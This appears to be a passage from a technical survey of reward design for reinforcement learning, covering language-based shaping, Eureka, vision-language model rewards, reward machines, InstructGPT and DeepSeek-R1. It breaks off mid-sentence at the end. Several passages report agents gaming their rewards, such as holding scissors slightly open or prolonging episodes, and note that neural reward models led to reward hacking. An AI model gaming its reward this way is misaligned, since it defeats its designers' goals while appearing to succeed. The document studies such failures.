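The game gives no reward for completing the first six instructions, so without the bonuses an agent would get no signal until the end. With the bonuses, it needs about ten correct decisions to reach the next reward. On the same rough assumption of even odds, that takes about $2^{10}$, or 1,000, attempts per instruction. An agent that masters each instruction before starting the next would need thousands of attempts instead of $10^{21}$.

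Each instruction sets a goal for a short stretch of play, and the agent chooses the moves to reach it. The only aim of the game is to score points, so the list of instructions as a whole is advice about the route.

### What people had to supply

The seven instructions are a simplified example. The list the agent received has 60 entries and leads through eight rooms. The first room takes 21 instructions, with nine to reach the key and 12 to go back and leave through a locked door. Kaplan and colleagues wrote this route by hand, using a set of 18 commands they had also devised.

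They also had to teach the network what the commands mean. They played through the game several times and saved 15,000 frames for training, plus 3,000 from a separate playthrough for testing. To label the frames, they wrote a *template-matching* program, which locates known images, such as the player's figure, in each frame. The program then listed the commands that each sequence of frames fulfilled.

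The labels therefore came from hand-written code that could already tell when the agent had completed a command. That code could have given the agent its bonuses directly, without any language. Kaplan and colleagues did something similar in a preliminary experiment, giving the agent a bonus for reaching locations they had marked in the first room. The agent reliably left the room and scored 400 on average. This matches the combined value of the key (100 points) and the door (300 points) given in *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

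The experiment shows that bonuses for intermediate goals are enough to solve the first room. The sentences might help in later rooms, because "climb down the ladder" has the same vector in every room and the agent can connect it with the same behaviour. Kaplan and colleagues report that the agent often completed a familiar command on its first attempt in another room. But 18 arbitrary code numbers would also stay the same from room to room, and the researchers didn't compare them with the sentences. They also didn't test the agent on a sentence outside the 18, so the results give little evidence about whether it could follow instructions in a person's own words.

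### Results and the held-out room

Kaplan and colleagues compared their agent with published results. The ones without instructions had only the game's points or, in the last row, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states (*intrinsic motivation*):

| Agent | Training frames | Score |
|---|---|---|
| With instructions | 10 million | 500 |
| Best of seven agents without instructions | 10 million | 76.4 |
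| A3C without instructions | 10 million | 0.1 |
| With instructions | 60 million | 3,500 |
| Best on the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym | Not stated | 2,500 |
| Intrinsic motivation, best run | 100 million | 6,600 |

In Kaplan et al.'s own test, an A3C agent trained without instructions still scored 0 after more than 200 million frames and usually died almost immediately.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that this is not an "apples-to-apples comparison", since only their agent had instructions. They argue that the extra help is the point of the method, and that people could realistically give such help outside a game. The comparison with an agent that used intrinsic motivation is less favourable. That agent had no route or list of commands, yet after 10 million frames it had explored as far into the game as the agent with instructions. Kaplan and colleagues lacked the resources to train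 for 100 million frames, so it is unclear which agent would have scored higher.

Kaplan et al. checked whether the network had learned the meaning of the commands or only memorised positions on the screen. They retrained it without frames from the second room and tested it on a playthrough that included that room. The error rate was 0.13%, compared with 0.20% for the network trained on every room. The ladders and other objects in the second room also appear elsewhere, so the test measured whether the network could recognise them in a new arrangement.

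These rates overstate how well the network performs, because most commands are not fulfilled at any given moment and a network that always answered "no" would also be right most of the time. The separate rates for each command are more informative. Sixteen of the 18 commands had no errors, and the other two had an error rate of 6.7%. That is one in 15, so some of these figures may rest on very few examples.

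The test frames also came from people who knew how to play. A learning agent gets into positions that no competent player would, and the network stays fixed while the agent trains. Reward models frozen in this way misled the Atari agents in experiments by Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. The ordered list limits the damage, since a false "yes" earns one bonus and skips one instruction.

### A bonus that stopped helping

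Breakout also served as a pilot for the bonuses. The agent got extra reward whenever the ball was directly above the paddle, and a penalty for losing a life. Template matching detected the ball and the paddle, so this version involved no sentences. Kaplan and colleagues compared it with ordinary A3C, which learned from the game's points:

| Training frames | Agent with the extra rewards |
|---|---|
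| 1.5 million | More than 120 points, over three times the score of A3C |
| 4.6 million | Level with A3C |
| 12.8 million | Worse than A3C |

In Breakout, keeping the paddle under the ball is good advice for a beginner. Later in the game, the ball moves faster than the paddle. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that following the ball is then less useful, but the agent still earned the bonus for doing so. They also point out that Breakout gives points for every brick, so A3C needed little help.

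A bonus of this kind can change which policy is best, unlike the shaping terms of Ng, Harada and Russell. The bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge can do this too. An agent that knew a better route could lose more in bonuses than it gained in points by taking it. The agent scored 3,500, so it was probably still too weak for this to matter.

### Earlier advice: rules that the reward can overrule

Kaplan and colleagues believed they were the first to guide reinforcement learning with instructions in natural language, but the idea of telling a program what to do is much older. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces it to an "Advice Taker" that John McCarthy described in 1959. The first working system, from 1981, took advice for a card game as expressions in the programming language LISP.

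In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let a person watch an agent learn and make suggestions at any time, in a simple programming language. One suggestion for a video game, reproduced in lecture notes from Kansas State University (2000), is to move east and then north if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north. The program converts each suggestion into additional parts of the neural network that estimates the value of actions. Further training adjusts those parts along with the rest of the network, so experience can refine the advice.

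In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) worked towards advising a learner in ordinary English. In their task, three simulated footballers try to keep the ball from two opponents and receive a constant reward for every moment they succeed. A program translates English sentences into CLANG, a formal language for coaching simulated teams. It translated about a third of new sentences completely correctly and most of the rest largely correctly.

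A second program applies the formal rules. Whenever the conditions of a rule are met, it adds 2 to the estimated value of the recommended action, or subtracts 2 if the rule advises against it:

$$Q(s, a) = Q_{\text{learned}}(s, a) + Q_{\text{advice}}(s, a), \qquad Q_{\text{advice}}(s, a) \in \{-2, 0, 2\} \text{ for a single rule}$$

The learning algorithm adjusts only the first term, so that the sum matches the returns the players get. If holding the ball is worth 10 and the advice adds 2, the learned term settles at 8. If the advice is bad, the learned term cancels it. The advice therefore affects early choices without changing the goal, much as initial Q-values do. In Kaplan et al.'s system, the bonuses are part of the reward, so more training can't correct them.

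Kuhlmann and colleagues tested four rules, which they had thought of while watching the players train. Each rule had five training runs, for comparison with five runs without advice:

| Advice | Effect on how long the players kept the ball |
|---|---|
| Hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres | Consistently longer |
| Pass to a teammate in a different quarter of the field that has no opponents | Longer |
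| Pass if no opponent is in the way | Somewhat longer |
| Don't pass along the edge of the field | No consistent benefit |

The first two rules improved the players' performance but, to the researchers' surprise, did not make them learn faster. Combining rules usually worked worse than using one alone. Kuhlmann and colleagues suspect that rules recommending different actions cancelled each other out.

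### Descriptions in people's own words

In both of these systems, advice had to end up as formal rules. Kaplan and colleagues avoided that step but used only their 18 sentences. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) used free-form descriptions by people recruited online. These workers watched three-second clips of people playing Montezuma's Revenge and wrote what they would tell a friend to do to play the same way. This produced 6,870 usable descriptions, although some were garbled, such as "ladder dwon and running this away".

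Their network, LEARN, estimates whether a description is related to what the agent has been doing. Its only information about the agent's behaviour is how often the agent has used each of the game's 18 actions, and it does not receive the screen. For the description "Jump over the skull while going to the left", a high share of jumps and moves to the left should count as related.

The program turns the estimate into a potential $\phi$, the probability that the actions are related to the description minus the probability that they aren't. The agent's extra reward is

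$$R_{\text{lang}} = \gamma\,\phi(f_t) - \phi(f_{t-1}),$$

where $f_t$ is the record of action frequencies up to step $t$. If the probability of a match rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the potential rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent receives 0.19. This is potential-based shaping, with the record of past actions counted as part of the state, so it leaves the best policy unchanged.

Goyal and colleagues tested LEARN on 15 short tasks that each required the agent to get from a fixed starting point to a fixed goal. They collected three descriptions of every task and trained ten agents on each description. Over 500,000 steps, agents completed their task an average of 1,529 times with language and 903 times without it. These figures imply an improvement of about 70%, although the paper's summary gives it as 60%. Agents with language reached 903 completions after about 358,000 steps,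 nearly 30% sooner than those without.

Language significantly sped up learning in 11 tasks, slowed it in one and made no significant difference in three. The task it slowed had descriptions such as "Jump once then down". The network had trouble with the word "jump", probably because the game has separate actions for jumping on the spot, to the left and to the right, and people use the same word for all of them.

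Incomplete descriptions caused another problem. In one task, the agent had to go left, pass under some skulls and climb down a ladder. Two of the three descriptions mentioned going down, and both helped. The third left out that step, which a person would have filled in by looking at the screen. The extra reward therefore discouraged the "down" action, and agents given this description learned no faster than those without language.

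A year later, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2020), in *PixL2R*, replaced the action frequencies with video from three cameras. In simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a window, they added the language-based reward to the dense reward the task designers had written. The average number of successes rose from 79.4 to 126.9 across 16 scenarios, which they had selected because the dense reward clearly beat a sparse one there. The language-based reward therefore improved on a reward that was already useful.

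However, the hand-written reward had also helped to produce the language-based one, because the videos that people described showed robots trained on the hand-written reward. One version of the network averaged over the words in a description, so their order had no effect. That version did at least as well (138.3 successes), so in these tasks it was enough to know which words a description contained.

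### Montezuma's Revenge without instructions

Agents now score far more in Montezuma's Revenge than the 3,500 points of 2017, and the strongest ones use no language. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, report an average of 196,312 for their method and compare it with earlier ones:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| RND (a reward for unfamiliar screens) | 8,152 |
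| MEME | 9,429 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | About 14,500 |
| Go-Explore, without knowledge of the game | 43,791 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan's method | 196,312 |

The first three methods in the table are forms of intrinsic motivation, while the last two reset the game to positions they have already reached. In Mhammedi and Cohan's method, the program plays many copies of the game side by side with nearly random moves. When the player dies in one copy, the program restarts it from the surviving copy with the highest score or, if there is a tie, the least familiar screen. A second phase trains a policy on the best runs, starting near the end of each run and working backwards.

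Knowledge of the game still helps. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that Go-Explore averaged 1,731,645 points when it was given the player's room and coordinates, the level and the number of keys. The human record at the time was 1.2 million. The knowledge it was given consisted of a few numbers read from the game, with no advice about where to go.

Resets are possible in a simulator but often impractical on a physical robot. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, doesn't use them. It learns its own skills, such as going right and down a ladder, by looking for behaviour that leads to otherwise hard-to-reach parts of the game. Skills it learned in the first room, after 0.4% of its training, also worked in rooms it had never entered, where it used ropes and avoided skulls. Kaplan and colleagues hoped to get this kind of transfer from English instructions.

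Lintunen and Machado object to hand-written intermediate goals in general, because "to give the agent its subgoals is to assume what should be discovered". The objection is strong when the aim is a high score, which the game already defines. It doesn't apply when a person wants a particular behaviour, such as leaving the sword where it is, because the agent can't discover that preference by exploring. Kaplan and colleagues measured only the game's score, so their experiments, like those with TAMER, show that human input can speed up learning but not that it can define a goal.

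### Instructions and feedback

Kaplan and colleagues wrote the whole list of instructions before the agent made its first move. The list therefore does not fit Metz and colleagues' description of feedback as something people produce for agents they observe acting. Nor is it evaluative advice, which *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines as information that critiques an agent's current or past behaviour.

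Najar and Chetouani have a more suitable term, *general advice*, for information that a teacher can give before learning starts because it doesn't depend on the current situation. They divide advice that does depend on the situation into guidance, which concerns future actions, and feedback, which concerns past ones. *A Survey On Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (2024) doesn't make these distinctions and puts "Natural Language Feedback/Instruction" under one heading.

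In the survey of human feedback as a knowledge representation, instructions count as feedback because of the channel they come through. Under the survey's conditions, prior knowledge must also be independent of the learning algorithm. A list of instructions meets this condition more easily than an approval or a comparison, which responds to behaviour the algorithm has produced. Instructions are therefore the clearest example of prior knowledge among the three forms, though the least clear example of feedback.

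Comparisons collected during training can correct a reward that goes wrong as the agent improves, such as the one that led to endless rallies in Pong. An instruction written in advance can't do this, and the Breakout bonus stayed in place after it had stopped being useful.

A person can also write instructions in response to what an agent does. People wrote the soccer rules after watching the players' mistakes, and Maclin and Shavlik let an observer give advice throughout training. They found that advice raised the agent's expected reward at whatever stage it came, and that a second round could raise it further.

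## Eureka and vision-language models: rewards produced from a written task description

Kaplan and colleagues had to train a network on thousands of labelled frames from Montezuma's Revenge before an agent could earn a bonus for following the instruction "climb down the ladder". By 2023, researchers could often skip this step by using models that companies had already trained on huge collections of text and images. A large language model such as GPT-4 can turn a task description into a working program. A *vision-language model* takes both images and text, and can relate a sentence to a picture from a game or robot simulator that it was not trained on. A person could therefore write a new sentence and get a learning signal from it without labelling any frames.

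Researchers have used language models to write the reward as code. They have also used vision-language models to score how well an image matches the task description, or to compare images and then fitted a reward to those comparisons.

### Eureka: a language model writes the reward code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the trial and error by which most designers arrive at a reward. Their program gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the states and actions. It then searches for a good reward function:

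1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on each one that runs without errors.
3. A *fitness function* $F$, which a person has written, measures how well each agent does the task.
4. The program returns the best of the 16 to GPT-4, with a summary of how $F$ and each part of the reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 new versions, and the cycle repeats.

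For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, producing up to 400 reward functions. When GPT-4 received only the values of $F$ instead of the summary in step 4, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

One of their examples is a reward for a robot hand that turns an object to a target position. An early version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, which rewards the hand for keeping away. A revision replaced the distance $d$ with $e^{-10d}$, which is highest when they touch. Another revision subtracted a penalty for spinning the object faster than 0.5:

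$$0.2\, e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)} \quad \text{if } \omega > 0.5$$

Here $\omega$ is the speed of rotation. The penalty wrongly shrinks as rotation gets faster, from 0.2 just above the limit to about 0.016 at twice the limit. Anyone who can read the code can find such a mistake, but it would be much harder to find in a neural network reward model.

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with rewards written by the experts who had designed the tasks. The comparison covered 29 tasks for ten simulated robots, with 20 of the tasks for a pair of five-fingered hands. Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 tasks (83%), with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The experts benefited from training settings that had been tuned for their rewards, but Eureka's search had the advantage of choosing each reward using the same $F$ later used in the comparison.

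Because $F$ already defines success, the comparison shows that Eureka can make a known goal easier to learn, but not that it can work out the goal from the text. The search also tests every reward with a single learning algorithm, so its rewards may overfit to that algorithm, as rewards tuned by hand often do.

A person can also help by supplying a first reward function for GPT-4 to revise. On every task where Ma and colleagues tried this, the revised reward was better than both the person's reward and the one Eureka produced unaided, even when the person's reward was poor. They suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them.

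The other is to comment on the agent's behaviour in words, in place of the automatic summary. Ma and colleagues used such comments to teach a simulated humanoid to run. Twenty people uninvolved in the work then compared videos of this agent with videos of one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the agent trained with comments, which ran a little more slowly but had a safer and more stable gait. This comparison covers only one behaviour, but it gives better evidence than the 29 tasks do that Eureka can pursue a goal that $F$ leaves out.

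### How often machine-written rewards fail

In June 2026, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, counted failures among the rewards that Eureka and a later method, URDP, generated for the 20 two-handed tasks. They ran both methods with a DeepSeek language model instead of GPT-4:

| Method | Rewards that gave no useful signal | Rewards that agents gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
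| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

With a reward of the first kind, the agent's reward and success rate stayed near zero. In a pot-lifting task, for example, the language model wrote a reward based on the pot's upward speed, which fluctuated too much to guide learning. When the agent gamed the reward, it scored highly but failed the task. One reward for opening a pair of scissors gave the agent credit for every moment they were open, so it held them slightly open.

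The percentages refer to all generated rewards, and Eureka discards most of them. An agent that holds the scissors ajar gets a low score from $F$, so the search should usually reject the reward that led to this behaviour. Gaming is more dangerous when nobody has written $F$, because a person then has to notice the gaming.

Yang and colleagues address this by giving the language model evidence about which quantities matter. They trained agents on 14 of the tasks with many different reward weights, recorded the effects on success, and built a causal graph from the results. A language model that received this graph wrote rewards for the other six tasks without revision. The average success rate was 0.85, compared with 0.09 when the language model had to generate the graph from the task description. The model could list quantities that sounded relevant but was poor at identifying which ones would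 help an agent learn.

Like a hand-specified reward, the result of either method is a fixed program that people can read and edit, but a machine wrote it. Eureka still needs a person to supply the task description, a simulator whose variables the code can use, and either $F$ or comments. Yang and colleagues' method replaces the rounds of revision with data from related tasks.

### Scoring how well an image matches a sentence

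Reward code needs quantities such as the position of the scissors, which a camera doesn't supply directly. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, computed the reward from images alone. They used CLIP, a multimodal embedding whose designers trained it to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. If $u$ is the vector of the task description and $v_t$ is the vector of the current image, the reward is their cosine similarity:

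$$r_t = \frac{u \cdot v_t}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v_t \rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Kaplan and colleagues had rejected this measure for their own network.

Rocamonde and colleagues tried to teach a simulated humanoid eight poses, each described in a phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of the researchers judged the test runs. The humanoid succeeded in all 100 runs for each of five poses: kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in a lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of runs, and never managed to stand on one leg or cross its arms.

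Of these poses, only standing up had a hand-written reward. As with the backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught, human input had to define the goal, here through a sentence instead of 900 comparisons. Only the largest publicly available version of CLIP was good enough.

A second sentence can make the score more precise. For the humanoid, this *baseline* was simply "a humanoid robot". The program draws a line through the vectors of the two sentences and finds the point on it, $\text{proj}(v)$, that is closest to the image's vector. With all the sentence and image vectors scaled to length 1, the reward becomes

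$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \big\lVert \alpha\, \text{proj}(v) + (1 - \alpha)\, v - u \big\rVert^2.$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, this equals the cosine similarity. When $\alpha$ is 1, only the position along the line matters, so details unrelated to the difference between "a humanoid robot" and "a humanoid robot kneeling" have no effect. Most values in between worked better than 0 or 1.

The score also depends on how the scene is drawn. In Mountain Car, agents failed to learn from the game's plain graphics but succeeded after the researchers added realistic textures to the mountain and the car.

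### MARVL: scores that fall as the robot approaches its goal

Zhou, Chen and colleagues examined similarity scores on simulated robot-arm tasks in *MARVL* (February 2026). They first calculated the scores along an expert run in which the arm presses a button. A useful reward would rise as the arm approached the button, but the scores fluctuated erratically and often dropped when the arm was close to it.

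They also compared the vectors of images from five tasks, each seen from three camera positions. The vectors clustered by camera position instead of by task. Images from one task often matched the instruction for another task about as well as they matched their own.

Many systems add the similarity score to a sparse reward for success:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \rho\, r_t^{\text{similarity}}$$

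Irrelevant behaviour often earns a small positive score, so an agent may collect more reward by prolonging the episode than by doing the task. The same can happen when a trainer gives constant approval.

MARVL makes three changes. Zhou and colleagues retrained the image network on 500 pictures from several cameras, so that its vectors depend more on the scene than on the viewpoint. They also divided each task into stages and measured progress from the starting image towards a target image for each stage. Finally, the program estimates the background score from the first 10,000 steps, uses that estimate to set a threshold, and suppresses scores below it.

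On eight robot-arm tasks, MARVL did better than earlier similarity methods and about as well as the hand-written dense reward. But people had to describe the stages, collect the target images by hand (though the researchers show that other models can generate them) and write the sparse reward, rather than just write a sentence. MARVL's reward is therefore partly hand-specified and partly learned. Rocamonde and colleagues' reward is entirely learned, although from captioned pictures rather than judgements of the agent.

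### RL-VLM-F: a model compares two images

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) returns to comparisons but has a vision-language model make them. The program picks two random images from the agent's experience and sends them, with the written goal, to a model such as GPT-4V or Gemini. The model first describes both images and discusses how well each achieves the goal. In a second step, it turns this analysis into a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better and −1 if there is no clear difference. The program discards pairs labelled −1 and fits a reward model to the rest with the Bradley-Terry formula. The agent trains on this reward, and its new behaviour supplies new images to compare.

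The same instructions to the model worked for all seven test tasks, which included balancing a pole, opening a drawer and folding a cloth, so a person had to write only the goal of each task. Wang and colleagues found that agents trained on the model's comparisons performed better than agents trained on its scores between 0 and 1 or on similarity scores from CLIP. The method learns the same kind of reward as Christiano and colleagues' did, but uses the model as the judge instead of a person.

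Christiano and colleagues found that single frames worked much worse than clips, but RL-VLM-F can use single images because a picture shows whether a drawer is open or a cloth is folded. A single image would be less useful for a goal such as a backflip, which is a movement.

### VLM-AR3L: rewarding progress as well as position

A reward model that scores single images can't represent every task. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test called RingWorld, in which an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. If every clockwise step led to a higher score, the starting point would need a higher score after one lap than it had before. That is impossible when each image has a fixed score, and agents trained on such scores failed.

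VLM-AR3L fits two networks to the model's comparisons. One gives each image an absolute score, as in RL-VLM-F. The other compares the current image with one from a few steps earlier. It gives a reward of 1 if it predicts with high confidence that the agent has made progress, −1 if it confidently predicts the opposite and 0 otherwise. To guard against inconsistent predictions, it makes each comparison in both orders. The total reward is a weighted average:

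$$R_t = \alpha\, R_{\text{absolute}}(s_t) + (1 - \alpha)\, R_{\text{relative}}(s_t, s_{t-k})$$

Both VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F solved all six of the simpler control tasks in the study. The success rates on four tasks in the open-ended game Minecraft differed:

| Task | Hand-written dense reward | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Milk a cow | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
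| Shear a sheep | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Hunt a cow | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

Each figure averages three training runs with five test episodes per run, so only the large differences are meaningful. VLM-AR3L clearly beat the hand-written reward at milking a cow, and the two performed about equally on the sheep and hunting tasks.

Accuracy depends heavily on which model is the judge. On 100 test comparisons per task, Gemini 2.0 Flash was correct between 70% and 91% of the time. Several smaller models were correct about half the time on most tasks, no better than guessing. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

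### When the model's answers are wrong

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) used two small open models as judges, which were correct 48% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. One of them chose whichever image came second in at least 80% of comparisons on each of its four tasks.

Müller and Kudenko's solution is to use the comparisons for potential-based shaping. A person writes a sparse reward of 1 for success, and the learned score $\hat{r}(s)$ only sets the potential:

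$$\Phi(s) = 0.9 \cdot \text{logistic}\big(\hat{r}(s)\big),$$

with a potential of 0 for final states. By Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, wrong answers can then slow learning down but can't change which policy is best. In one test, a simulated judge got every comparison wrong, and agents still learned to open a door. By contrast, adding RL-VLM-F's score directly to the sparse reward interfered with learning in three of five tasks.

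In the resulting mixture, the hand-written reward sets the goal, and the model's comparisons only help the agent to find it. The drawback is that somebody has to write a test for success, which RL-VLM-F doesn't need.

Müller and Kudenko also summarise a 2025 comparison of these approaches by Klissarov and colleagues. Reward models fitted to comparisons made by an AI worked best, though they were noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour. Rewards written as code matched the true goal better than similarity scores did, but they needed a useful symbolic description of the environment.

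Comparisons don't always work better than scores, however. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on robot and human videos from 24 collections, using the time elapsed in each video as a label for progress. They used the model's judgements to improve a robot policy that already succeeded in 55.6% of simulated trials. Progress scores raised this to 58.9% and comparisons to 56.6%, while the simulator's reward raised it to 60.7%. These differences are small, and each figure comes from a single trained policy.

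On four tasks with real robots, Wu and colleagues used progress scores to choose which of the robot's own attempts it should imitate. Scores from their specially trained model improved performance on all four tasks. Scores from the same model without the extra training raised success from 8% to 95% at pulling a tissue from a box, but cut it from 47% to 18% at opening a drawer. A general model's rewards can therefore help on one task and harm on another, and a person has to test the robot on each task to find out whether they help.

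### Recognising ordered sub-goals

Kaplan and colleagues' idea of an ordered list of goals has also returned. Choi, Jeong and Han (2026), in *Subgoals as Compass*, applied it to a small game in which an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. They divided an expert's run into 20 stages, described each stage in words and labelled two frames from it. CLIP itself stays unchanged. For a new image $o$, the program estimates the probability $p(n \mid o)$ that it belongs to stage $n$, using both the descriptions and the labelled frames. The reward is

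$$\hat{r}(o) = \sum_{n=1}^{20} w_n\, p(n \mid o),$$

where the weights $w_n$ rise from 0 for the first stage to 19 for the last. If an image has a probability of 0.7 of belonging to stage 6 and 0.3 of belonging to stage 7, the reward is $0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 6 = 5.3$. Images that resemble none of the labelled frames earn nothing.

Agents reached near-perfect success within a million steps. Agents rewarded for similarity to a description of the final goal learned nothing useful, and neither did those rewarded with a weighted sum of similarities to the stage descriptions. The descriptions alone were evidently not enough to tell the stages apart, so the method also needed the 40 labelled frames. That is far fewer than Kaplan and colleagues needed, but someone also has to provide an expert run and choose the stages. The reward is learned, except for the weights, which the designer sets.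 The method failed to teach a humanoid to get up from the floor, partly because it rewarded irrelevant images that looked similar to the right ones.

### Reward machines written from text

Choi and colleagues' reward depends only on the current image, so it can't take account of earlier events that have left no visible trace. A *reward machine* adds the missing memory. It consists of a few states and rules for moving between them, and each move can earn a reward. For the instruction "reach a triangle, then a circle", three states are enough:

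| State | What it records | If the agent reaches a triangle | If the agent reaches a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | Nothing done yet | Move to $u_1$, reward 0 | Stay in $u_0$, reward 0 |
| $u_1$ | Triangle reached | Stay in $u_1$, reward 0 | Move to $u_2$, reward 1 |
| $u_2$ | Task complete | The episode is over | The episode is over |

The agent earns 1 for reaching the circle only if it has already been to a triangle. The policy receives the machine's state along with the image, so it can learn that the circle is worth visiting only in $u_1$. Kaplan and colleagues' list works like a reward machine whose states form a single line. Other machines can have branches for tasks the agent may do in any order, loops for tasks it should repeat, and a failure state for things it must avoid.

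Designers used to write both the machine and the code that recognises events such as reaching a triangle. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) gave the first job to a language model and the second to a vision-language model, which labels the events in each image. The labels are sometimes wrong, so the program keeps a probability for each state of the machine. Suppose that it is certain the machine is in $u_0$, that the agent has a 10% chance of reaching a triangle on this step, and that the vision-language model detects 90% of such events but gives a false alarm on 5% of other steps. If it reports a triangle, the probability that the machine has moved to $u_1$ is

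$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.67.$$

The agent's reward on each step is the change in the expected total reward the machine has given so far, plus a shaping term for progress.

Parac and colleagues trained agents on stored behaviour for 12 tasks in three simulated environments. On all 12, their method beat the alternatives, including two in which a vision-language model judged the whole task at once. For putting a cube in a drawer, the success rate was 0.87, compared with 0.06 for the best alternative. The method's weakest result with the robot arm was on closing and locking a drawer and a window. The success rate was 0.53 with the model's labels but 0.97 with correct ones, because the model was bad at recognising when the drawer and window were closed.

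The language model wrote a correct machine in 114 of 120 attempts. However, Parac and colleagues trained the agents with machines written by experts, so the success rates reflect mislabelled images but not mistakes in turning the instruction into a machine. A person still describes the task and the environment's physical constraints, and labels some stored runs so that the program can estimate how often the vision-language model is wrong. Anyone can read and correct the machine's rules, but a neural network determines when they apply.

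## Human rankings and checkable rewards in training language models: InstructGPT and DeepSeek-R1

Companies that train language models need rewards for tasks a program can check, such as solving maths problems, and for tasks it can't, such as writing a good story. Two well-known systems show how companies have chosen between human feedback and hand-specified rewards. InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022, learned from people's rankings of its answers. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, got most of its reward from programs that checked whether its answers were correct.

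### InstructGPT: from comparing clips to ranking answers

InstructGPT started as GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word on web pages. Predicting text is a different objective from doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to close the gap, and trained the model in three steps:

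1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A reward model learned from the rankings.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trained the language model to maximise the predicted reward on 31,000 prompts, with no further human labels.

Here the prompt is the state, and the whole answer is one action. The episode ends after that answer, so the model can't keep collecting reward by putting off the goal.

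Ranking gets more out of each reading than judging pairs. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. Ouyang and colleagues first mixed all these comparisons together as separate examples, but the reward model overfitted because comparisons from one ranking have so much in common. They then processed each ranking as a unit, with the loss

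$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \text{logistic}\big( r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) \big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the better answer in a pair and $y_l$ is the worse one. This is the Bradley-Terry loss that Christiano and colleagues used, except that each answer gets a single reward instead of a sum over steps.

The third step also has a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

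$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made an answer 100 times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.46$. Most of the rankings covered answers the model gave before reinforcement learning, and the penalty keeps the model near the kind of answer that people have already judged. Christiano and colleagues instead collected new comparisons to avoid failures like the endless rallies in Pong.

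Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. In tasks where the answer should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

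Contractors who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had. But contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of people outside their training data about 70% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say the method aligns the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with human values in general. The contractors also had to guess what the users who wrote the prompts wanted.

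### DeepSeek-R1: a reward for being right

By 2025, demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning had become a common recipe, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek's researchers tried leaving out both the demonstrations and the learned reward. Their first model, R1-Zero, had two hand-specified rewards with equal weight:

- The accuracy reward is for a correct answer. In maths, the model puts its final answer in a box and a program compares it with the known solution. In programming, a computer runs the model's code on a set of test cases.
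- The format reward is for enclosing the reasoning between markers that separate it from the answer.

The researchers did not use a neural reward model on these tasks because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model would take a lot of computing power and complicate the whole process.

R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and the program worked out the advantage of each answer by comparing its reward $r_i$ with the others:

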